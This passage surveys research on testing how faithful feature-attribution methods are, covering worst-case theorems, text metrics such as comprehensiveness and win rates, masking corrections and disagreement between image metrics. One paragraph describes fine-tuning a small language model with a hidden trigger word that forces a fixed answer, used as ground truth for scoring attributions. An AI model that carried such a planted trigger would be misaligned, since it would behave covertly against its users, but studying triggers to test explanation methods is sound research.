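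Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), where f(x′) may be an average over several reference inputs. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem has two main assumptions. Some reference inputs must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any given way near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition.

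Two models with one feature each are enough to illustrate the proof. Both take the input x = 1, with 0 as the reference input.

- Model A is f(x) = x. It rises with a slope of 1 everywhere.
- Model B rises with a slope of 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2.

Both models give 0 at the reference input and 1 at x = 1, so by completeness both attributions are 1. Raising x to 1.1 increases the output of A by 0.1 and lowers that of B by 0.2. One can combine any attribution with any local behaviour by changing the function's shape between the reference input and the neighbourhood of x. For example, the attribution can be zero even where the slope is steep.

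Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who must decide between two kinds of local behaviour from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of recognising the first kind and sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider an average case, with models of the form axⁿ − x in which a is random. Under their conditions, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight tabular and image datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing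 at detecting whether the change had an effect and at finding the direction of that effect. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods were comparable to guessing.

The theorem still allows complete methods to divide the difference between two outputs correctly, which is their stated purpose. They also describe local behaviour reliably if the model is linear, and extra knowledge about the model could help in other cases. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes because it doesn't depend on a distant reference input.

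For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. They established the right answer in their own experiments this way, using 20 altered copies of each input. A borrower who can get 20 predictions at different incomes doesn't need an attribution to find out whether a higher income helps. This works less well for someone who has no particular feature in mind, or who is asking about large groups of pixels, where the number of combinations grows very quickly and many of the altered images would be unfamiliar to the model.

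### From constructed models to trained ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that if a method is unfaithful in a controlled environment, we cannot rely on it elsewhere. A failure on one hand-built network refutes the claim that a method works on every network of that kind. But it doesn't show how often the method fails on trained networks, which may rarely behave like the constructed one. The colour counter's number detector, for instance, rises from 0 to 1 and back to 0 within two brightness levels, and the path that integrated gradients follows to the input has to cross this spike. Few trained networks are likely to respond so abruptly.

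*XAI-Units* offers some direct evidence, because it tests hand-built and trained networks on the same data. For the logical OR, the error of gradient times input was 3.287 on the hand-built network and 0.066 on the trained one. For conflicts, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads a conflict over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. For interactions, the error of integrated gradients rose from 0.000 to 0.084. This may be because integrated gradients evaluates the network at values of c between 0 and 1, which never occur in the data, so the two networks can differ freely there.

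Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to answer with one fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained one version more aggressively, and it lost most of its other abilities, scoring 8.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 49.8% for the original model and 50.8% for the milder version. They scored five attribution methods by comparing the attribution on the trigger word with the attribution on the rest of the prompt, with higher scores being better. The attributions matched the expected answer better on the aggressively trained version. Removing one token at a time scored 1.000 on that version and only 0.078 on the milder one, while integrated gradients scored 0.040 and −0.006. The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, but on the milder one the differences between them were small compared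 with the variation from prompt to prompt.

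## Testing attributions for language models

The model in the "Bumfuzzle" experiment answered with one fixed token, so it was clear which output an attribution had to explain. Language models usually write longer texts, in which each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Anyone testing an attribution has to decide which of these outputs to score and how to remove a word from a text.

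### Which output to score

The simplest approach treats every generated token as a separate classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that any attribution method for classifiers can then score the preceding tokens. To explain a whole sentence, existing methods typically add up each prompt word's scores over all the tokens in the sentence and ignore the scores of text the model wrote itself.

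Scoring only the direct effect of each word on the answer can hide prompt words that matter. Suppose a prompt gives the price of a ticket and the number of travellers, and the model writes down the total cost before saying whether the budget covers it. The direct scores for the final answer may be 0.8 for the written total, 0.2 for the price and 0 for the number of travellers. If the total depends equally on the price and the number of travellers, the price should get 0.2 + 0.8·0.5 = 0.6 and the number of travellers 0.8·0.5 = 0.4.

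Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows all such paths. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales each generated token's scores to add up to 1. With these scores as the rows of a matrix A, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix and each power of A adds the paths with one more step. Setting negative scores to zero hides words that made the answer less likely. As with the positive-only rules that Sixt and colleagues studied, a long chain of non-negative steps might also lose track of the output it is meant to explain.

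One can also score the whole distribution over next tokens instead of a single token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compare the distributions p and q before and after a perturbation by their Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For classification tasks, Huang and Chan apply it where the model writes the label. For longer texts, they apply it at every fifth generated token and average the results. Comparing distributions avoids the need to choose a target word, but it counts changes that hardly affect the meaning, such as a shift from "film" to "movie".

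### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for text in a benchmark called ERASER, and both became standard. Let r be the words an explanation highlights and f(x) the probability of the predicted class. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction depended on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, meaning that those words are almost enough to support the prediction by themselves. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a single point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to a single point on an insertion curve.

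*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. Suppose that deleting those two words instead leaves a score of 0.70, because "witty" is still there. Comprehensiveness is then 0.08. The two words are nearly enough for the prediction but hardly necessary for it, much like x₁ in the three-feature model.

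A language model may also be able to answer a question without the text. If a passage states that Paris is the capital of France and the question is what the capital of France is, the model can probably answer from what it learned in training. Deleting the sentence then barely changes the output, so comprehensiveness is near zero for every ranking of the passage's words. No change to the input can remove that knowledge, so the low score doesn't show whether the model used the passage when it was present.

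Running the model without the passage at least identifies such cases. Basu and Chakraborty include a similar check in their measure, normalised score retention:

NSR = [f(r alone) − f(∅)] / [f(x) − f(∅)]

Here f(∅) is the score when the prompt contains its instructions but no text to classify. It is meant to measure the model's prior leaning towards a label. In the film example f(∅) is 0.50, so NSR is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If a model scored 0.97 with the text and 0.95 without it, the denominator would be 0.02, and a change of 0.01 in the score would move NSR by 0.5. Such examples give little evidence about which words matter.

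### Comparison with random words

Removing text tends to lower a model's score whichever words one removes, so a large drop is weak evidence for an explanation. ICE therefore compares the highlighted words with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets with a lower NSR. The test also gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random sets with an NSR at least as high) / 51

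Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and "anti-faithful" below 50%.

The random control can reverse the verdict. ICE and ERASER's comprehensiveness gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 tests on reasoning steps written by language models. In 49 of these, the comprehensiveness score exceeded 0.5, which Basu and Chakraborty counted as a pass, but the win rate was too low to pass ICE. One explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a win rate of 19%.

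"Anti-faithful" is a misleading name, however, because NSR only tests sufficiency. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values rank x₃ first in the three-feature model, although x₃ alone gives an output of 0.4 and x₁ or x₂ alone gives 0.6. If the explanation can highlight only one feature, x₃ loses to the other two and ties with itself. Ties don't count as wins, so the win rate is 0%, even though both attributions are correct under their own definitions.

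Ties also lower the chance level in very short texts. If a text has five tokens and the explanation highlights one at random, a random one-token set matches it a fifth of the time. These ties alone lower the expected win rate from 50% to 40%.

### Two ways to remove words

Basu and Chakraborty removed the words outside the highlighted set in two ways, which they call operators. Deletion takes the words out and closes the gaps. Retrieval infill replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that suggest a label. In the film example, infill turns the review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which lowers the score to 0.61 and NSR to 0.39. The infilled text keeps the original length but is no more natural than the shortened text.

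They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, highlighting the 20% of tokens ranked highest by either attention or gradients. The table shows some of the win rates for attention, in per cent. SST-2 contains short film reviews and IMDB contains long ones. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in AG News is to identify the topic of a news item.

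| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3 | 77.5 |

The first row is an extreme case. In five of the 28 pairs of model and dataset, changing the operator moved the win rate across 55%, and in half of the pairs the two results were less than three points apart. On long reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text leaves little that resembles a review. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both operators and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. That is sensible, but agreement between the two doesn't rule out a shared flaw, and both measure only sufficiency.

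With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, dataset and method were anti-faithful, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In some film reviews, the gradient for Llama 3.1 highlighted "a" instead of words such as "gorgeous", and it beat none of the random sets. But nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, close to that of a random ranking. The anti-faithful label depends only on a win-rate threshold, so an explanation with that label was not necessarily significantly worse than random.

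The wording of the prompt mattered too. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention had a win rate of 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a shorter one. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of the reviews correctly with these prompts, respectively, so its answers may have had little to do with the text.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested six other languages. The lowest and highest win rates for attention were both in German, at 12.0% for DeepSeek with infill and 82.7% for Qwen 2.5 with deletion. One of their most striking results, a 15.8% win rate for attention with GPT-2 in French, is less secure, because a separate check of how many tokens to highlight gives 49.0% for the same model, language and method, also with 20% of tokens highlighted. When they translated English reviews into French, attention's win rate for GPT-2 was 37.6%, so the choice of dataset also affects comparisons between languages.

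On 100 SST-2 sentences, replacing words with a special token instead of deleting them lowered GPT-2's win rate for attention from 59.8% to 12.9% with a token for unknown words and 13.4% with a padding token. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs. If the model gives the same output for every masked text, every comparison is a tie and counts as a loss, which may explain why the win rates are so far below 50%.

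### Controlling how much text remains

Soft masking avoids a fixed cut-off such as the top 20%. Zhao and Shan (2024) proposed keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The test replaces the embedding of a dropped word, the vector that represents it inside the model, with zeros. Let D be the Hellinger distance between the original output and the output for the masked text, and D₀ the distance when every word is zeroed. The soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, is

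Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness, instead keeps each word with probability 1 − sᵢ and divides the resulting distance by D₀. A higher score is again better.

This test is flawed because the scores also determine how much text remains. Suppose one method gives four words the scores (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and another gives them (0.64, 0.36, 0.16, 0.04). Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second only 1.2. The first will probably get a better Soft-NS simply because the model sees more of the text.

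Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For π = 0.3, the first map needs α = 2 and the second α = 1, which makes them identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. The table shows the effect for Llama 3.1 on IMDB. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention, and value zeroing blanks each token's internal representation in turn.

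| Attribution | Expected number of words kept | Original Soft-NS | Corrected Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The original score ranks random numbers above three real methods. The corrected score ranks random numbers last and moves value zeroing from last place to second. Values cannot be compared across the two columns, because the corrected score averages over many levels of masking.

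The correction helped much less with comprehensiveness. On SST-2 with Mistral, the random control had the best corrected Soft-NC of all nine attributions. Grad-ELLM had the highest average over five datasets for both models, but with Llama it falls to fourth place without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The scores on BoolQ ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, which means that zeroing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them. Huang and Chan had also used these measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset.

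Testers also choose whether to recompute the model's attention weights for the masked text, as in the results above, or freeze them at their original values. When Huang and Chan froze the weights, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of nine on Soft-NC with Llama, though it stayed first with Mistral. The two versions test different things, since a model with recomputed weights can use other evidence in place of the masked words.

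The power transform leaves a word's score of exactly 0 unchanged for any positive α, so a map with many zeros cannot reach a high π. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from any input the model normally receives.

### Interventions the model was trained on

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, would reject a test of this kind unless the training had prepared the model for it. They define faithfulness relative to a set of interventions, such as masking one word, and require two things. Under "agreement", the attribution must predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ:

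|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output's logit and Δ̂ the change that the attribution implies. Under "validity", the interventions must be training-supported, meaning that the model was trained on such altered inputs or explicitly regularised for them. This is meant to rule out off-distribution inputs.

Ordinary language models learn to predict the next token from complete text, so they don't learn to handle missing words. Zeroed embeddings therefore fail the validity condition for these models, and ICE's two operators probably do too. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* added masked text during fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs include it in the initial training of their model, Steerling-8B.

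Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens. For each block of text, training draws a random masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and penalises the model for wrong guesses at the masked positions. The mask token therefore comes to mean "no information here" at every level of masking. Using the company's own comparison, Madsen and colleagues report that the finished model scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Training a model this way is too expensive for someone auditing an existing one.

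Training on masked text justifies testing Steerling-8B by masking words in its input, but deleting them could still be invalid. Like the fine-tuning in F-Fidelity, this training also teaches the model to compensate for missing input, so masking a word the model relied on may change its output little.

The attributions for Steerling-8B do not fully meet the standard either. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when the mask token replaces it, but they compute the scores with integrated gradients, using the mask token as the reference input. Masked training covers only the two ends of the path from mask to word, not the whole path as they describe, because a point halfway along it blends the mask's vector with the word's. The scores can also differ from the importance they define, since integrated gradients does not always match the effect of removing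 a single feature, as with x₁ in the three-feature model.

### Attribution to features inside the model

Removal tests can also score a model's internal parts, such as attention heads. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark does this. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's original preference between two answers remains. It plots this measure against the number of components kept and reports the area under the curve, but larger sets dominate this area, and even a random order scores about 0.25.

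A sparse autoencoder provides smaller parts to test. This separate network rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used film reviews to test attributions to such features in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

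They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a review's sentiment from the autoencoder's features, and used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between the scores and these changes for 116 features. "Size" is the correlation between their absolute values.

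| Probe and score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, the probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP values had moderate, statistically significant correlations with the size of the steering effect, but their correlations with its direction were not significant. Part of the mismatch may arise because SHAP explained the probe while the steering tested GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

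The failure on direction has a simpler explanation for the linear probe. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews, which gives feature j the score

wⱼ · (mean activation in these reviews − mean activation in 100 background reviews)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of reviews come from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is mostly sampling noise. If a feature has a weight of 2 and its mean activation is 0.48 in one set and 0.50 in the other, its score is −0.04, although raising the feature would raise the probe's output. Steering raises the feature, so the weight is the natural predictor of the direction, and it did much better.

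Scores for single reviews avoid this averaging. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effect of switching off one active feature at a time in 100 reviews. The correlation with the direction of the effect was still weak, averaging 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. Attribution methods for the neural network correlated much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement among methods is not evidence that they are right.

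In another test, with 100 pairs of sentences for each kind of edit, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. They measured how often SHAP ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it hadn't. For single sentences, the result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where chance is 0.5. GPT-2 did respond to the deletions: its logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. It may also matter that the features of a deleted word are often inactive in the remaining sentence, leaving little to highlight in an attribution for that sentence.

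## Whether the metrics agree with one another

A metric for attribution maps is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if they reflect faithfulness. A metric can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, argue that checking validity would require the correct maps, which nobody has for an ordinary network. Reliability is easier to check, and they regard it as a precondition for validity.

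### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. In their analogy, the network is the person who takes the tests, each attribution method is one test, and each image is a rater who administers all of them. The metric supplies the marks. They check three things:

- inter-rater reliability, or whether the metric ranks the attribution methods in the same order on every image;
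- inter-method reliability, or whether the scores of different attribution methods rise and fall together from image to image;
- internal consistency, or whether two metrics that are both meant to measure faithfulness give similar scores to the same maps.

They measure inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e the disagreement one would expect by chance. Suppose a metric ranks three methods 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences between the ranks are 0, 1 and 1, so D_o is 2/3. For two ranks drawn at random from all six, the average squared difference is 1.6, so α is about 0.58. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. With thousands of images and no ties, α is practically the average Spearman correlation between the rankings for two images.

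Tomsett and colleagues used a convolutional network that classified 86% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared four attribution methods (the size of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP) and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. Their metrics were faithfulness correlation, estimated from 100 pixels, and AOPC, the average drop in output as pixels are removed, measured in both removal orders. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours. The table shows α.

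| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

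Researchers often treat α values below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value here is well below that. Even the 0.48 is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images and so made the rankings look more alike. An evaluator could raise α just by including an obviously poor method.

A low α may reflect real differences in a method's faithfulness between images rather than a fault in the metric. In the three-feature model, gradient times input and Shapley values give the same scores at (0.3, 0.3, 1) and different ones at (1, 1, 1). A valid metric would therefore rank them equal at the first input but might not at the second. Repeating the measurement on the same image can separate such variation from noise. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times on each of 256 images for Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels. On large photographs, the random draws accounted for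 a far larger share of the variation in scores when the team removed pixels than when it removed segments.

Inter-method reliability ranged from 0.13 for faithfulness correlation to 0.67 for AOPC. A high value isn't obviously good. If an image's class probability falls easily whichever pixels one replaces, every method gets a high AOPC on that image, so the metric partly measures the image rather than the attribution map.

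The same effect may explain why, in the test of internal consistency, AOPC scores for SHAP maps in the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant pixels are removed first and bad when the least relevant are removed first, so SHAP tended to do badly on one test for the images where it did well on the other. Faithfulness correlation was almost unrelated to either version of AOPC, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.34.

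The two orders also ranked the methods almost oppositely. Gradient times input and SHAP ranked highest when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps do well in the second order because they give low scores to large patches of uniform colour, which contain little information, so replacing them has little effect. They also point out that for methods with signed scores, "least relevant" meant the most negative pixels rather than those closest to zero. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and on such images negative scores seemed to make the results worse. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80%, the signed methods beat the random control.

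This result comes from one network on one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration that metrics can be unreliable, not as a general conclusion.

### High correlations and different winners

Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight image datasets, more than a dozen attribution methods and a larger set of metrics. Most metrics again correlated weakly with one another. The weight-randomisation test and the Impact Coverage test were almost uncorrelated, although both intervene directly, the first on the model and the second on the image. Binder and colleagues had found a similar conflict between randomisation and occlusion.

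Impact Coverage pastes a patch designed to change the predicted class into the image, and measures how well the highest-scoring pixels overlap with the patch. It gave the most consistent rankings on the three datasets of large photographs. Gevaert and colleagues note that such patches have strong contrasts, so a method that only finds high-contrast areas would probably do well. They add that the network may not need the whole patch. Impact Coverage could therefore rank methods consistently without measuring how well they find the pixels the network uses.

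Gevaert and colleagues also compared versions of the same metric with different replacement values (a constant, blur or random noise). On ImageNet the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and they conclude that the versions provide largely redundant information. This result and the finding by Picard and colleagues that rankings change with the replacement value can both be true, because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores over images and averaged the results over methods. Suppose method A has deletion areas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on three images with a constant colour, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with blur. Method B has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with both. The correlation between the two versions is 1 for each method, yet A has the lower (better) area on every image with the constant colour and B does with blur. A high correlation over images therefore doesn't justify testing only one replacement value.

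The results also varied between datasets. DeepSHAP, which is related to DeepLIFT but needs more computation, outperformed it on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but did worse on a majority of MNIST digits by almost all metrics. XRAI, a method that scores image regions, passed the weight-randomisation test on MNIST but failed it on other datasets. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that users should evaluate methods on the data and model they intend to apply them to.

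### Changing the network, the data or the removal order

In the 2024 conference paper *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues directly examined the rankings of attribution methods. They ran deletion tests for eight methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, in both removal orders, for a total of 26 cases. The datasets contained satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs. They compared rankings using three networks and three of the datasets, and counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

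| What changed between the two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order | 0 of 9 |

If the top method of eight drops to fifth place and the four below it each move up one, the correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.76. Rankings can therefore miss the threshold and still be similar, although some of the correlations were below 0.6. Duan and colleagues repeated four cases with ROAD's noisy linear imputation, which was designed to make rankings more consistent, and again found no strong correlation between the rankings.

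The two removal orders do not agree strongly, which argues against running only one. Gevaert and colleagues had proposed doing so because they found that scores in the two orders were strongly related across images. As with replacement values, that relation does not guarantee that the same method will score best in both orders.

For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking of methods after 200 passes through the data differed only slightly from the rankings after 100 and 150. If the rankings were mostly noise, they would probably have changed more. The differences between networks and datasets are therefore likely systematic, but this result doesn't establish their cause. A method may really be more faithful on one network than on another, as guided backpropagation is on networks without ReLUs, or the networks may react differently to missing pixels.

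Duan and colleagues combine all 26 rankings into one score, called Meta-Rank. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, the difference between their scores should be

log(P / (1 − P))

For example, a method that wins 20 of the 26 comparisons with another method should score about 1.2 more than it. Gradient times input scored highest (2.32), followed by integrated gradients (2.07) and DeepLIFT (1.08). Deconvolution scored lowest (−3.97). The scores add up to zero, so a negative score means only that a method did worse than the average of these eight.

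Duan and colleagues hope that the bias from removing pixels will largely cancel out across more varied cases. Averaging can cancel biases that differ between cases, but all 26 cases rely on removing pixels. The three leading methods all multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference input. Picard and colleagues showed for linear models that this multiplication can favour a method in deletion tests, so part of the three methods' lead may come from the test.

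### Maps that should score badly

Researchers can test a metric's validity without knowing the correct map by giving it a map that is certainly wrong. The edge detector produces such a map because it ignores the network, yet it scored best in one of Tomsett and colleagues' removal orders. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues designed naive maps to expose weaknesses in metrics for class-activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (May 2026).

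A popular metric for these maps, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map, which darkens the low-scoring pixels, and measures the relative fall in the class probability. A smaller fall is better. A map with a score of 1 everywhere leaves the image untouched and gets a perfect result. An existing metric called ADCC tries to prevent this by combining three quantities:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

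Complexity is the share of the map that is active, so a map that highlights everything scores poorly. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map computed for the darkened image.

Domeniconi and colleagues got good scores on both Average Drop and ADCC with HalfCAM, a fake attribution method that gives every pixel a score of 0.5 except for one pixel with 0 and one with 1. The two exceptions keep the other scores at 0.5 when the software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying a picture by HalfCAM dims it, and a network can often still recognise a dimmed picture. If the class probability falls by 10% and coherency is 1, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's results on both metrics were comparable to those of real attribution methods.

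The ARCC metric replaces the Average Drop term in ADCC with 1/ROAD. Here ROAD is the class probability after removing the least important pixels minus the probability after removing the most important ones, averaged over four fractions of the image. Nearly all of HalfCAM's pixels are tied, so their order is arbitrary and ROAD should be close to zero. If ROAD were 0.02, 1/ROAD would be 50 and ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06. ARCC and ROAD both gave all the naive maps low scores.

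Domeniconi and colleagues then compared the metrics with a ground truth. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for all six classes, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images, so the networks must have relied on the shapes. They took the shape's pixels as the ground truth and measured a map's quality by its cosine similarity to those pixels. Across ten attribution methods, ARCC correlated best with this quality and Average Drop worst. On FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good.

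The evidence against Average Drop is convincing, because it was the worst metric on both datasets and HalfCAM shows why. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less certain. The shapes are often small, and cosine similarity penalises maps that spread beyond them. A uniform map has a similarity of 0.2 to a shape that covers 4% of the image. ARCC's complexity term also penalises spread-out maps, so ARCC has an advantage when the evidence is compact. The same term would penalise a faithful map for a wolf classifier that relies on a whole field of snow.

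Domeniconi and colleagues also value ARCC because it responds to the size of the scores. Raising every score in one map to the power 1/8 left ROAD at 0.71 but lowered ARCC from 0.83 to 0.63. But nobody knows which version of the map is more faithful.

### Rankings in 2026

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR workshop, 2026) used six metrics to test eleven attribution methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. The models were a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The table lists the top-scoring methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided IG and IG-IDGI are variants of integrated gradients.

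| Network | Best average rank over six metrics | Best insertion area | Best deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Grad-CAM (0.630) | Guided IG (0.038) |
| ViT-Base | Grad-CAM, and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (3.33 each) | Grad-CAM (0.525) | Guided IG (0.068) |
| CLIP | IG-IDGI (3.33) | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (0.397) | IG-IDGI (0.062) |

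Of the eleven methods, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area on the ResNet-50 but the worst deletion area, 0.165. The two metrics often rank coarse and sharp maps differently, and averaging them does not resolve the disagreement. Guided backpropagation had the best average rank on the ResNet-50, but the worst on ViT-Base and the second worst on CLIP.

The average ranks are also less precise than they look. On ViT-Base and CLIP, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient had identical insertion and deletion areas, presumably because these networks have no ReLUs, so the two methods produce the same maps. Their average ranks on CLIP still differed, at 8.17 and 7.67, because of infidelity and sensitivity, two metrics that use random samples. If the maps are the same, chance alone moved the average rank by 0.5, more than the 0.34 that separated the top three methods on CLIP. Two of the six metrics,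 PIC and AIC, have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average counts one result twice. Counting it once would move Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50 from second place to a three-way tie for third.

The medical results are harder to interpret because the eleven methods include no random control. On BreastMNIST, a set of ultrasound images, the ResNet-50's gradient maps had an insertion area of 0.855 and a deletion area of 0.915. A random ranking would have equal areas on average if both tests used the same replacement value, so these maps may be no better than chance. On two other medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to one class. Kowsar and colleagues point this out but still rank the methods on those datasets in their tables.

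### Shared toolkits and the settings they leave open

Software toolkits such as Quantus, which Hedström and colleagues described in 2023, provide ready-made evaluation metrics, so research groups don't each have to write their own. Sharing code makes results easier to reproduce and errors easier to find, but it can also spread an error to every user, as happened with the faulty DeepLIFT step in Captum.

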